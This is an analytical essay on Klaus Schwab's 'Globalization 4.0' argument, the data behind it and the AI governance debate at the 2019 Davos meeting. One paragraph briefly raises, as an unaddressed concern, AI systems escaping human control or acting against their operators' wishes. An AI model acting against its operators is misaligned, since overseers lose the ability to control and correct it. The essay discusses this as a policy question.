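# Klaus Schwab's "Globalization 4.0" essay and the 2019 Davos meeting

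## What did Schwab mean by "Globalization 4.0", and where did the idea come from?

Globalization 4.0 is Klaus Schwab's name for a new phase of world economic integration, based more on linked digital systems and flows of ideas and services than on trade in goods. Schwab, a German engineer and economist, popularized the term in November 2018. Two months later, in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that artificial intelligence and related technologies had outgrown the institutions that governments built after 1945, and that leaders had to design a new "global architecture".

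Schwab founded the World Economic Forum in 1971 and chaired it until April 2025. The Forum is a foundation near Geneva that gathers business, political and civil-society leaders each January in the Swiss resort of Davos. For the 2019 meeting, the World Economic Forum (2018) announced 3,000 participants and more than 400 working sessions, with over 100 governments and 1,000 companies taking part at the highest level. The meeting cannot pass laws or bind governments, so its influence comes from who attends and which subjects the Forum chooses for discussion. Larry Fink of the asset manager BlackRock and André Hoffmann of the drug company Roche now co-chair the Forum. In December 2026 its board offered the chair to Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, who is due to start in March 2027, according to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026).

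### The Fourth Industrial Revolution

The "4.0" comes from Schwab's earlier idea of a fourth industrial revolution. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2015, Schwab (2015) wrote that this revolution was under way. The first had used water and steam power to mechanize production, the second had used electric power for mass production, and the third had used electronics and information technology to automate production. The fourth builds on the third and blurs the lines between physical, digital and biological technologies. His examples include AI, robotics, autonomous vehicles, biotechnology, energy storage and quantum computing. A book of the same title came out on 15 January 2016, according to the World Economic Forum's *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016), and the theme of that year's Davos meeting was "Mastering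 the Fourth Industrial Revolution".

Schwab (2016), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, added dates. He placed the first revolution between about 1760 and 1840, the second in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and the third from the 1960s on, with mainframes, then personal computers, then the internet. The fourth "began at the turn of this century", with the mobile internet, cheap sensors and machine learning. These dates are not settled. In the 2019 essay, which Majalla's *Globalization 4.0* reproduces in full, Schwab started the third revolution in the 1970s. Two members of the Forum's staff, Philbeck and Davis (2019), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, started it just after the Second World War.

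Schwab acknowledged that some academics saw all of this as a late stage of the third industrial revolution. He gave three reasons for calling it a fourth: the technologies develop at an exponential pace, they combine across nearly every field and industry, and they transform whole systems of production, management and government.

Schwab's argument from speed is weak on his own evidence. He compared the spindle, which took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe, with the internet, which spread worldwide in under a decade, to show that technologies now spread faster. But his list places the internet in the third revolution, and he noted in the same passage that 4 billion people still had no access to it. He also attributed AI's progress to exponential growth in computing power, which began well before 2000.

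Breadth is a better reason, since gene sequencing and new materials are more than faster computers. To illustrate the effect on whole systems, Schwab compared the three biggest companies in Detroit with the three biggest in Silicon Valley. The Detroit companies had revenues of $250 billion and 1.2 million employees in 1990. The Silicon Valley companies had revenues of $247 billion and 137,000 employees in 2014. The Silicon Valley companies needed far fewer workers for similar revenue, but the comparison is between different industries, so it does not show a single industry changing.

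Schwab's colleagues Philbeck and Davis described the term and the concept as "not especially academic in nature" and said that their purpose was to help people make sense of technological change and act on it. They also distinguished the concept from "Industry 4.0", a German label from 2011 for the digitization of manufacturing, which Schwab had included in his broader account.

The 2015 article included an early version of Schwab's later argument about institutions. He wrote that present regulatory systems developed alongside the Second Industrial Revolution, when officials had time to study a problem and then write rules from the top down. Regulators facing the new technologies would need "agile" governance, meaning they would have to adapt continuously and work closely with business and civil society. In the book, he extended this criticism to the global level, where he found the institutions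 for managing new technology inadequate or missing.

### Counting globalizations

The "4.0" implies three earlier phases of globalization, which the World Economic Forum set out in its white paper *Globalization 4.0* (April 2019). The first ran up to 1914. Capital, goods and people crossed borders in large volumes, often without passports, and only a handful of international bodies existed, such as the International Telegraph Union (1865) and the Universal Postal Union (1874). The second ran from the Second World War to the late 1990s, when governments built most of the modern trade and financial institutions and multinational companies spread. The third, from the late 1990s until "very recently", brought the internet, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and China's entry into the WTO.

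These phases do not match the industrial revolutions. The first globalization covers the later part of the first industrial revolution and most of the second. The second globalization began decades after electricity and the assembly line, and the computer revolution started in the middle of it. The third globalization began about thirty years after the first mainframes. Schwab dates the start of the Fourth Industrial Revolution to around 2000, close to the start of the third globalization.

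The World Economic Forum's *A brief history of globalization* (2019) shows the lag between an industrial revolution and the globalization that follows. It links the trade boom after 1945 to the car and the aeroplane, both products of the Second Industrial Revolution, and the boom after 1989 to the internet, a product of the third. Such a delay is plausible. Davis and O'Halloran (2018), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution is driving Globalization 4.0*, argued that a technology changes the world only when it becomes a system. Their example is the shipping container, which transformed trade once common standards in the mid-1960s fixed its dimensions and lifting points, so that cranes, ships and trucks everywhere could handle it.

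Politics can also override technology. Davis and O'Halloran pointed out that integration peaked in 1914 and did not recover until the second half of the twentieth century, although technology kept improving throughout. According to the World Economic Forum history, exports were 14% of world output just before the First World War. Trade had fallen to 5% by 1945, and exports did not return to 14% until 1989.

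Schwab used the two counts to support a claim about institutions. In his *Foreword* for Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, Schwab (2019) wrote that the creation of important global norms and standards had matched each industrial revolution. The white paper's history only loosely supports this. The telegraph and postal unions fit the pattern, but the United Nations and the Bretton Woods institutions (the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank) came out of a world war and a depression, long after the Second Industrial Revolution and before the third had properly begun.

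The trade economist Richard Baldwin addressed the numbering in December 2018 in *If this is Globalization 4.0, what were the other three?* Baldwin (2018) sorted the phases by what crosses borders. In his account, the driving force is arbitrage, which means profiting from price differences between countries by buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive.

Before 1914, steam power made it worthwhile to trade goods between countries, with almost no government support or international rules. After the Second World War, trade was still in goods, but governments now shared out the gains and losses at home and set up rule-based institutions abroad. From about 1990, communication technology let companies in rich countries move factories and their know-how to places with low wages. In Globalization 4.0, service work will move in a similar way. Pay for similar work can differ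 tenfold between countries, and online freelancing platforms, better telecommunications and machine translation let people in one country work remotely in offices in another. Baldwin called this "telemigration".

Baldwin's third phase starts somewhat earlier than the white paper's, and his fourth is much narrower. It predicts that office and professional workers in rich countries will face foreign competition as factory workers did, which can be checked against employment and wage figures. Baldwin also admitted that his own theory had only three steps, or "unbundlings". He reached four globalizations by dividing the age of trade in goods in two, based on a change in policy rather than a new technology. He was more anxious than Schwab about the pace and thought governments might have to slow the process down. In *An alternative view of Globalization 4.0, and how to get there*, published on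 the Forum's website, Standing (2019) summarized Baldwin's scheme and then proposed another reading, inspired by the economic historian Karl Polanyi.

Baldwin mentioned that others had used the phrase before. In March 2018, eight months before Schwab's article, Geneva's Graduate Institute, for example, published a dossier titled "Globalization 4.0: Evolution or Revolution?", with Baldwin among the contributors. Its introduction, Global Challenges' *Globalisation Unbound* (2018), already tied the term to AI and the digital revolution, and raised the question of how multilateral rules would adapt while digital flows went largely unregulated.

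The press also used its own dates, as in Bloomberg's *Davos 2019 Is All About Globalization 4.0. So What Is That?* (2019). All these accounts say that the first globalization ended at the First World War and that globalization resumed after the Second, but they differ on what followed.

| Count | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolutions: Schwab, 2016 book | c. 1760–1840 | Late 19th to early 20th century | From the 1960s | From about 2000 |
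| Globalizations: World Economic Forum, white paper | To 1914 | Second World War to late 1990s | Late 1990s until "very recently" | Taking shape in 2019 |
| Globalizations: World Economic Forum, history | 19th century to 1914 | 1945 to 1989 | From 1989 | Beginning in 2019 |
| Globalizations: Baldwin | Before the First World War | After the Second World War | From about 1990 | Still to come in 2018 |
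| Globalizations: Global Challenges | 19th century to 1914 | 1945 to 1970 | From the mid-1980s | Early stages in 2018 |
| Globalizations: Bloomberg | 1820 to 1914 | 1945 to about 1990 | From about 1990 | The 2019 Davos theme |

### Globalization and globalism

In his article *Globalization 4.0*, dated 5 November 2018, Schwab wrote that the slow and uneven recovery from the 2008 financial crisis had left a large part of society embittered with politicians and the whole economic system, and that populism had become an attractive alternative. In his view, populists confuse globalization with globalism. He defined globalization as the result of advancing technology and the movement of people, goods and ideas, and globalism as a belief that ranks the "neoliberal global order" above national interests. He argued that nobody can deny globalization, but that it is "highly debatable" whether every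 policy should be globalist.

When Schwab wrote the essay, the United States had left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, and trade wars had returned. He quoted voters' demand to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign that won Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. He did not mention Brexit or Donald Trump by name, but the Forum's white paper listed both as signs of a new era.

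The distinction between globalization and globalism let Schwab concede something to the critics without giving up on integration. His position had shifted slightly. In March 2017, in *Klaus Schwab: We need a new narrative for globalization*, he had attacked "market extremism" and called the tension between globalism and nationalism "artificial", since people are local, national and global citizens at once. By late 2018 he was willing to drop globalism. Before the Davos meeting, he told Business Insider that globalization "is a fact" and that he was not an unconditional advocate of free trade.

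Schwab's distinction between globalization and globalism is probably less clear than he made it. The white paper attributes much of globalization to policy: average tariffs on industrial goods in the major economies fell from 22% to under 5% between 1947 and 1993 because governments negotiated them down. Voters who want tariffs back are therefore disputing a choice rather than a fact of technology. The World Economic Forum's own history also departs from Schwab's definition, describing globalism merely as "the idea that one should take a global perspective".

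Schwab wrote that the new era would improve people's lives only if corporate, local, national and international governance adapted in time. He rejected protectionism and called for a "new social compact" that would make citizens secure enough at home to stay open to the world. He also wanted institutions redesigned "from the ground up", but the article gives little detail about what the new ones should look like. He asked the international community for "wider engagement and heightened imagination" and named no treaty or organization that would follow.

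### From theme to white paper

On the day Schwab's shorter article appeared, the Forum announced Globalization 4.0 as its Davos theme, with a subtitle about "Shaping a Global Architecture" to suit the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Schwab, the Forum's founder, made the longer argument ten weeks later in *Globalization 4.0. A New Architecture for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, published in *Foreign Affairs* on 16 January 2019 (Schwab, 2019). The meeting ran from 22 to 25 January. Because the essay argued for a theme already chosen, the discussion of the same subject at Davos a week later is not independent evidence that leaders agreed with it.

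The meaning of the term shifted. In November, Globalization 4.0 was an era that four changes were together bringing about, but the list of changes varied. Schwab listed new technologies, ecological limits, a world with several centres of power and rising inequality. The Forum's announcement the same day left out inequality and counted the decline of multilateralism as a separate change. In the January essay, the core of Globalization 4.0 is the connection of national digital systems and the flow of ideas and services between them. Six days later, in Schwab's foreword, the term "refers to shaping a global collaborative architecture" that makes full use of the new technologies for everyone's benefit.

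The last of these three definitions describes a project, while the other two describe a state of affairs. Switching between the two meanings makes the argument harder to test, because evidence that digital flows are growing can be mistaken for evidence that the world needs the architecture. The essay's definition is the most useful of the three because people can measure cross-border data and services.

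The World Economic Forum also prepared a consultation draft, *Globalization 4.0*, for the meeting. In it, Richard Samans, one of the Forum's managing directors, invited comments and promised a final version that would include ideas from Davos. The Forum published that version as a white paper, *"Operating System Upgrade" Needed to Renew Globalization, Avoid Future Crises*, on 2 April 2019, ten years to the day after the London summit at which the G20 countries agreed a joint response to the financial crisis. Its tone is more cautious than Schwab's in November. Schwab had dismissed "tinkering" with existing institutions, whereas the white paper presents a plan to strengthen and add to the United Nations and Bretton Woods systems. It also carries a disclaimer that it is not a formal position of the Forum or its members.

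## How does the essay get from AI to a new global architecture?

In his January 2019 essay, Schwab named AI as one of three leading technologies of the Fourth Industrial Revolution, with autonomous vehicles and the Internet of Things (machines and everyday objects that exchange data online). He did not argue from AI alone. His case also covers trade, big companies, jobs and elections, and it has seven steps:

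1. Trade in physical goods is losing importance. Exports are about a fifth of world output, the highest share in history, but the share has stopped rising. Companies will compete less on low costs and more on innovation and automation.
2. Digital flows now drive integration. Cross-border bandwidth grew 45-fold from 2005 to 2016.
3. Network effects concentrate wealth and power. A network effect means that a service becomes more useful to each user as more people join, so a digital company can keep growing until it serves the whole world. Founders and investors take most of the gains.
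4. AI and robots displace workers in the West, and even more in Bangladesh, the Philippines and Vietnam, which took over much of the West's manufacturing.
5. Algorithms choose much of what people read, disinformation spreads, and citizens lose trust in governments, courts and the media.
6. No existing international organization can cope, because governments built the post-war system for an economy of planes, cars, factories and early computers.
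7. Reform is therefore not enough. Government leaders, with help from business and civil society, must create a new global architecture before technological change sets its own rules.

Schwab gave figures for trade, data and the growth of digital companies, but none for the claim that international organizations cannot cope, although his conclusion depends on that claim.

### Data and goods

Schwab relied on a study by the consultancy McKinsey & Company for the shift from goods to data. He did not give its title, but the editor of a Russian translation of his essay identified it as a February 2016 report by the firm's research arm. McKinsey Global Institute's *Digital globalization* contains the sentence Schwab quoted, which is that digital flows now add more to GDP growth than trade in goods does. It also gives the 45-fold figure, as growth "since 2005". The end date of 2016 probably comes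 from *The ascendancy of international data flows*, in which two McKinsey partners, Bughin and Lund (2017), estimated that traffic would reach 400 terabits per second by the end of 2016. Bughin paired the same two numbers in *Go with the flows*.

Schwab wrote that McKinsey predicted another fivefold increase by 2022, but McKinsey's page predicts a ninefold increase over five years. Schwab may have mixed two sources, since a fivefold forecast appears in Quartz's *E-commerce is driving a new phase of globalization*, which describes a report that put growth since 2005 at about 80-fold. His number was closer to the actual growth. According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the international bandwidth in use rose from 153 terabits per second in 2015 to 1,126 in 2022. At a steady rate, that is about fourfold in five years and five and a half times in six.

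The claim about GDP is less certain than Schwab suggested. McKinsey estimated that all cross-border flows together had raised world output by 10.1% over a decade, worth $7.8 trillion in 2014, and attributed $2.8 trillion of this to data. A year later, Bughin and Lund put the contribution of data at $2.3 trillion and wrote that it had "nearly matched" the value of trade in goods. Using data from more than 150 countries over 20 years, they modelled each country's growth from its capital, labour and productivity, and assumed that productivity would rise with international flows. But flows of goods, money, people and data tend to rise together, so it is hard to tell how much growth each one causes. Bughin and Lund called their estimate "only a first benchmark" that needed further verification, whereas Schwab repeated the original claim without any such warning.

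Bandwidth also measures the volume of data rather than its value, and a streamed film uses far more of it than a contract worth millions. Bughin and Lund acknowledged that part of the growth came from richer content. Some of the data serves trade in goods, about 12% of which went through international e-commerce. The figures support the claim that trade in goods had stopped outgrowing the world economy while data traffic grew very fast, which is narrower than Schwab's claim.

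### Companies, jobs and disinformation

To show the power of digital companies, Schwab compared how long inventions took to reach 50 million users. Planes and cars each took more than 60 years, computers 14, mobile phones 12, and the Chinese app WeChat only one. A popular chart by Visual Capitalist has matching figures for planes, cars, computers and phones. The WeChat figure is right if it counts registered users. Marbridge Daily's *Tencent's Weixin Users Reach Over 50 Mln* (2011) reported that the app, launched in January 2011, had more than 50 million registered users by the end of November, but only 20 million active ones.

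The comparison is uneven anyway, since a car is expensive and a messaging app is free to anyone who already has a phone. On the same chart, the mobile game Pokémon Go reached 50 million users in 19 days, so speed of adoption is a poor guide to how much a technology should worry governments. Schwab gets better support from Marbridge Daily's report that Tencent, the company behind WeChat, had linked the app to its existing services, including the messaging service QQ. A company can use a large existing audience to launch its next product, which is one way power becomes concentrated.

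Schwab conceded that the railway, oil and computer giants of earlier eras had also benefited from winner-takes-all markets, until natural limits or laws curbed their growth. Digital companies may face fewer natural limits, but he did not explain why national competition law would fail this time.

Schwab wrote that robots "are replacing" skilled workers in sewing and other trades in Bangladesh, the Philippines and Vietnam, but he cited no source. VietNamNet's *86% of textile workers at risk from automation* reported on an earlier study of South-East Asia by the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. The study put 86% of Vietnam's wage workers in textiles, clothing and footwear at high risk of automation, with 88% in Cambodia and 64% in Indonesia. It also found that factories had so far upgraded their technology in small steps, and that they commonly retrained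 redundant workers and moved them to other departments.

According to SupplyChainBrain, the ILO expected companies to install sewing robots in Europe and the United States, close to customers, rather than in Asia. The region's 9 million textile, clothing and footwear workers, most of them young women, would then lose work to robots on another continent. This differs from what Schwab described, but it arguably helps his case for international action, because the workers' own governments cannot regulate factories abroad.

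More recent evidence from the region shows little displacement by AI so far. eTrade for all summarized ILO estimates that 22.9% of workers in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), nearly 80 million people, had jobs with more than minimal exposure to generative AI in 2025, and reported no evidence of large-scale job losses. The ILO (2026) cautioned that exposure measures only which tasks AI could technically take over or assist, and that the outcome depends on adoption, skills and policy. Although the estimates do not cover sewing robots or Bangladesh, which is outside ASEAN, they show that AI can be technically able to do some of a job's tasks without the job being lost. Schwab's essay conflated technical possibility with job loss.

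Schwab gave the least support for his point about disinformation. He cited no source for his claims that disinformation campaigns had distorted recent elections in the West and that trust was at or near a record low. He then left disinformation out of his list of subjects for international cooperation.

### Three options and three principles

Schwab offered governments three options. They could protect the losers with safety nets, help for job seekers and good healthcare. They could leave markets alone and hope the wealth would spread. Or they could design and govern "inclusive platforms and systems" suited to the new technologies. He favoured the third, but he defined these platforms by their intended results and did not describe one.

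Schwab's historical example does not fit that choice well. He praised the programmes of Presidents Kennedy and Johnson in the 1960s, when the United States put a man on the moon and halved its poverty rate. These national programmes of public investment and social protection were much closer to safety nets than to inclusive platforms, and they did not need a new global architecture. The options also overlap, since later in the essay he wanted tax revenue to pay for education and reskilling, which is a way of protecting the losers.

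At the international level, Schwab wanted governments to focus on cybersecurity, the uses of AI, the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and agreements on intellectual property and data protection. He put cybersecurity first because he thought trade needs a safe internet, as it once needed safe sea lanes. He also asked central bankers and policymakers to agree on how to use blockchain, the shared record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin. He called for countries to coordinate on climate change as well.

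Schwab set out three principles to guide the work. All the relevant players should take part, with governments leading, business supplying innovation and civil society guarding the public interest. Social and national cohesion should be central, which he thought impossible without "bottom-up decision-making" by citizens. And countries should prefer coordination to cooperation, meaning that they would share objectives but choose their own strategies instead of carrying out a common one. He reasoned that shared values are rare, so shared interests are a more practical basis for agreement.

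The call for bottom-up decisions is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, in which leaders design the architecture. Schwab proposed no way for citizens to take part.

### What Schwab proposed for AI

Schwab's proposal on AI is two sentences long. He wrote that AI "can do as much harm as good and requires careful regulation", and that the United States, China and other states competing for leadership "should agree on what is and isn't allowed".

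This is sensible but incomplete. Schwab named the right countries, since rules that left out either the United States or China would miss many of the leading developers. But he did not say which uses of AI states should forbid, which institution should host the talks or how anyone would verify compliance. He also gave rivals no reason to comply. That omission is serious because he had just written that AI and related technologies were starting to determine national power. A government that believes this has reason to break the agreement in secret and to suspect its rivals of doing the same.

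The essay doesn't discuss AI escaping human control. Schwab's other articles before Davos come closer. *Four Ways to Win the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, published in *Fortune* (Schwab, 2018), warned that technologies "will shape us" if left unmanaged, and that malicious "lone wolves" had raised the risk of harm. *The Great Reconstruction*, published in Project Syndicate, called for schools to teach creativity, critical thinking and empathy so that technology would stay subordinate to human needs. Schwab was worried about societies that adapt too slowly and people who misuse tools. An AI system that acts against its operators' wishes is a different problem, and rules about permitted uses would not solve it. Regulators would also need to examine how companies train and test their systems.

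Schwab was also inconsistent about who should write the rules for AI. In *Fortune*, he told business readers to create norms with others, and to expect more regulation if they did not move to "sensible self-regulation". Three weeks later, in *Foreign Affairs*, he assigned the regulation of AI to states.

Schwab's tax proposal is much more specific. International agreements would let governments tax the activities of digital platforms in the countries where their users live, instead of taxing labour more heavily, and spend the money on education and reskilling. Most governments would have a reason to sign because they would gain revenue. The few countries where the platforms are based could lose revenue, and Schwab did not discuss how to persuade them to sign.

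Governments were already negotiating on this idea. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, had published an interim report on taxing the digital economy in March 2018. By December, countries were working on a global solution and owed the G20 a final report in 2020, according to the OECD's tax director, Saint-Amans (2018). A wider group of countries, set up by the OECD and the G20, met on 23 and 24 January 2019, during the Davos meeting. Austaxpolicy reported that 264 delegates from 95 jurisdictions attended. They agreed to explore several proposals to give more taxing rights to the countries where users or customers are, according to the OECD's *Addressing the Tax Challenges of the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2019). None of them had committed to a result, but an existing organization was already handling Schwab's most concrete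 proposal while he was calling for new organizations.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The OECD was also working on AI. In May 2018, one of its committees agreed to form an expert group on AI principles, and the OECD then brought together more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. On 22 May 2019, four months after the essay, 42 countries adopted the resulting principles, which the OECD (2019) described as the first intergovernmental policy guidelines on AI. Schwab's statement that there was "very little discussion" of how to regulate technologies was wrong, at least for AI.

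Schwab's claim that no organization could cope is harder to refute. He wanted the main rivals to agree on what AI may do, and the OECD process did not produce such an agreement. Its principles were guidelines, and China was not among the 42 countries. However, Schwab did not examine any existing organization's record or show that none could produce an agreement. He argued that the system dates from an earlier technological age, but old institutions can take on new work. For example, the International Telegraph Union of 1865 became the International Telecommunication Union, which now allocates radio frequencies for satellites.

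Even if every existing organization were failing, a new architecture might fail for the same reasons. Governments that will not give the United Nations authority over AI may be no more willing to give it to a successor. Schwab compared the present with 1945, but by his own account the conditions that helped leaders build the first architecture have gone. He wrote that the United States played a leading role then and set up the institutions that supported the global system, but that the world now has several centres of power and few shared values.

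Schwab's preference for coordination is also in tension with his claim that the old system has "run its course". His examples of coordination are the Paris Agreement on climate change and the Sustainable Development Goals, a set of global targets for 2030. Both let countries choose their own strategies, and both came out of the United Nations in 2015. If these are the models, the old system can still produce what he wanted.

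A more charitable reading removes much of the contradiction. An architecture is the whole set of institutions, agreements and norms, so it can be new even if many of its parts are old. Reform that "will not be enough" can also still be useful. In *Project Syndicate*, Schwab wanted to "redesign" existing institutions, and in *Fortune* he wanted governments to "reinvent" the United Nations and Bretton Woods framework, much of which needed "a reboot". In the November article on the World Economic Forum (2018) website, the task was still to draft a blueprint. The consultation draft for Schwab's Davos meeting goes further, describing the multilateral core of the international system as "absolutely indispensable" and treating soft law (standards and guidelines without legal force) as a possible stepping stone to formal rules.

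On this reading, the Paris Agreement is an example of new architecture built within existing institutions, and Schwab is claiming that such institutions need new tasks, faster methods and more participants. This is probably what he meant, and it is easier to defend than the essay's more dramatic sentences.

Schwab's principle of coordination does not solve the problem with AI. Coordination works well when each country's effort is useful even if others do less. A country that cuts its emissions or its poverty rate, for example, achieves something by itself. By contrast, two rivals that both want to exceed a limit on AI could each write their own laws to enforce it, as the principle allows, but neither would have much reason to keep to it without some way of checking on the other.

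## How did leaders and commentators respond?

Schwab wanted the United States and China to agree on what AI may do, but neither Donald Trump nor Xi Jinping came to Davos in January 2019. Kempe's *Davos special edition* (2019) reported that Narendra Modi of India, Emmanuel Macron of France and Theresa May of Britain also stayed away. Trump cancelled at the last minute because of a government shutdown, which also kept home what would have been one of the largest American delegations in the meeting's history. CGTN's *The future of globalization 4.0 requires countries to work together* (2019), a Chinese state media commentary, explained that Macron faced street protests and was hosting his own summit, and that the British parliament had just rejected May's Brexit agreement.

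The United States and China were observing a 90-day truce in their tariff war. If talks failed by 1 March, the United States could raise duties on $200 billion of Chinese goods from 10% to 25%, the South China Morning Post reported. Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, warned the meeting about China's "state-centered economic model" hours before Wang Qishan, China's vice-president, addressed it. An agreement on AI was unlikely that week, but the speeches show the positions the different sides would have taken in a negotiation.

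AI still dominated the conversation. Kempe, head of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote that hundreds of executives spent the week on a technology few of them had heard of a couple of years earlier. Hackett (2019), in *Who Should Govern Your Data?*, wrote that data privacy was just as hard to avoid because companies wanted more data for machine learning, while politicians and the public wanted limits on its use.

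### The session on rules for AI

The Forum held a session on AI, "Setting Rules for the AI Race", on the afternoon of 24 January. The panel's task was to discuss which shared principles would help make AI safe and ethical, according to the World Economic Forum's *Setting Rules for the AI Race* (2019). Nicholas Thompson, then editor in chief of *Wired*, moderated. The speakers were Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese venture capitalist and AI researcher; Amitabh Kant, chief executive of the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, and the only speaker who worked for a government; Amy Webb, a futurist at New York University; Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of Siemens; and David Siegel, founder of the hedge fund Two Sigma.

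According to Swarup (2019), in *Setting Rules for Artificial Intelligence*, Lee and Kant both thought that too much early regulation would kill the industry, but they disagreed about who should write the rules. If there had to be rules, Lee wanted each country to set its own, while Kant preferred an international consortium of countries and companies. Kant's idea is close to Schwab's principle that governments and business should work together, and Lee's to his principle that countries should choose separate strategies. Schwab had presented these principles as parts of one programme, but on the panel they were alternatives.

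Webb was more worried about concentration. She argued that nine companies controlled the future of AI: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple in the United States, and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent in China. She distrusted both America's lack of oversight and China's total oversight, and wanted national and international standards, according to Business Insider's *An NYU professor says the debate about the future of AI is* (2019). Snabe also worried about concentration, and warned that unequal access to data and platforms would create a "monster".

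Gao and Pan, in *WEF*, reported for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN that Lee considered AI "just a tool" and so wanted to govern the people who use it rather than the algorithms. Swarup recorded a related suggestion, that governments could adapt existing laws in fields such as health and telecommunications instead of regulating the technology as a whole. This would work for many ordinary uses, but less well for systems whose decisions nobody can explain, a problem the panel also raised, because a regulator can't easily tell whether the user or the software is at fault.

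Asked whether drones should be able to decide on their own to kill, the speakers on Thompson's panel agreed only that humans must be involved, according to Gao and Pan. This was the closest anyone on the panel came to the kind of limit Schwab had asked for. The agreement left open what "involved" means, which could be anything from approving each strike to activating the drone.

### Calls for oversight

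The leaders of Germany, Japan, South Africa and China all called for some global oversight of technology. Bennhold's *New York Times* report, *World Leaders at Davos Call for Global Rules on Tech*, described this as a clear signal of growing international interest. But the four did not appear to be acting together and named different parts of the industry, according to ETCentric's summary of the report, *At Davos, a Call for Worldwide Oversight of Tech, Including AI* (2019). For example, Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe focused on data.

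German chancellor Angela Merkel came closest to Schwab's argument. In *Speech by Federal Chancellor Angela Merkel at the 49th World Economic Forum*, Merkel (2019) listed three subjects that lacked global agreements: the ownership and use of data, the ethics of AI, and genetic engineering. "As yet, I don't see a global architecture to deal with them," she said. She could not imagine every major economic power finding a different answer. She rejected the American model, in which private companies hold most of the data, and the Chinese one, in which the state has extensive access to it. She offered the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as an imperfect start.

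Merkel also supplied some of the evidence missing from Schwab's essay. She said international organizations reform very slowly, citing the years it took to change voting shares at the International Monetary Fund and to raise the World Bank's capital. She called it a "warning shot" that impatient countries had meanwhile set up their own bodies, including a new Asian investment bank.

She therefore reached a more conservative conclusion than Schwab. She wanted to reform the existing institutions to reflect the real balance of power, and she warned against casually discarding what the founders of the United Nations had learned from the war. Her examples support her conclusion better than his, because if established powers are slow to share influence in the International Monetary Fund, they will probably be just as slow to do so in a new organization.

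Merkel cited a November 2018 conference at Versailles, where countries agreed to redefine the kilogram, as an example of successful cooperation, though she admitted the example was slightly tongue-in-cheek. It's an easy case, because every country gains from a common kilogram and none gains by secretly using another. But a limit on military or commercial AI would give each signatory a reason to cheat.

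South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, went further than Merkel on institutions, saying he would support "an overarching body" to set standards for many aspects of technology (*New York Times*, quoted in Gerd, *World Leaders at Davos Call for Global Rules on Technology*). He named cybersecurity as a priority and said that African Union leaders would discuss data rules. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, was more specific, saying that the next African Union summit would consider common technical standards and data protection norms for digital identity systems across the continent (Kagame, 2019). A regional plan like this is easier to carry out because it doesn't need the agreement of the United States or China, but it can't restrain the companies and governments that lead in AI.

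### Business and early regulation

Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, argued against regulating technology so soon. He said at an event that Alibaba sponsored with the World Bank that humans were at a "very, very early stage of technology". Zillman (2019) reported in *At Davos, World Leaders Are Calling for Tech Regulation* that Ma compared early rules to making shoes for a three-year-old and telling him, "All your life you have to wear these shoes." Ma also complained that people at Davos worried about job losses, data security and monopolies but never about what would happen if technology stopped advancing.

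Ma had a point, since detailed rules for a technology that nobody understands will often be wrong. But his comparison supports rules that are easy to revise, because parents do buy shoes for a three-year-old and replace them when they no longer fit. This is roughly what Schwab meant by "agile" governance. Ma also had an obvious interest in the matter, as the head of a company that regulators might restrain.

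Other business figures were divided. Rod Beckstrom, a former head of ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet addresses, told one panel that Europe had gone wrong with the GDPR. He suggested a privacy amendment to the American constitution instead, which Hackett, the moderator, called "provocative, if quixotic". Yet SupplyChainBrain's *Tech Optimism at Davos Tempered by Trade Anxiety and Regulation* (2019) reported that political leaders and technology executives broadly agreed on stricter government oversight, after a year of privacy scandals at Facebook. The two accounts are compatible, since an executive can welcome oversight in general and still oppose a particular law.

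### Wang, Soros and the hope of agreed limits

Wang Qishan supported Schwab's theme. He said countries had to shape the new global architecture together and jointly build a system of rules for technology. He attached conditions, according to the official highlights in China Daily's *Chinese Vice-President Wang Qishan delivers speech in Davos* (2019). Countries should adopt rules in phases and leave broad space for innovation, and the rules should not follow only the standards of developed countries. States should also respect one another's sovereignty and refrain from seeking "technological hegemony". Kempe quoted Wang's further call to respect countries' "independent choices of model of technology management". Kempe found this worrying and noted that Wang did not mention privacy.

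The World Economic Forum's news release, *China a Committed Global Partner Affirms Vice-President Wang* (2019), quotes the sentence about shaping the global architecture but omits the conditions on technology. Someone who read only the release would think China had endorsed Schwab's plan outright.

Wang asked for nearly the same thing as what Schwab called coordination, in which countries choose their own strategies. China, like every other country, could therefore join Schwab's architecture without changing how it used AI at home.

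George Soros, the financier and founder of the Open Society Foundations, spoke the following evening about China's conduct at home. He argued that machine learning gives repressive governments "instruments of control" that help authoritarian states and threaten open ones. His main example was China's planned social credit system, which would gather information about each person in a central database so that algorithms could judge whether that person threatened the one-party state. He called Xi Jinping "the most dangerous opponent" of open societies. Soros (2019) said in *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum* that a year earlier he had wanted to bring China deeper into the institutions of global governance, but Xi's behaviour had changed his mind. He now wanted the United States to crack down on the Chinese telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei.

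Soros gave little evidence that AI favours authoritarian states on balance. He admitted that the social credit system was not yet fully operational, and he did not consider what open societies might gain from the same technology. He would have had a stronger case for the narrower claim that surveillance software is more dangerous where no court or free press can stop a government from misusing it, and that such a government has no reason to accept foreign limits on it. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying dismissed the speech, contrasting countries that open doors and build roads with those that close doors and build walls, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese President 'Most Dangerous Enemy' of Free Societies*.

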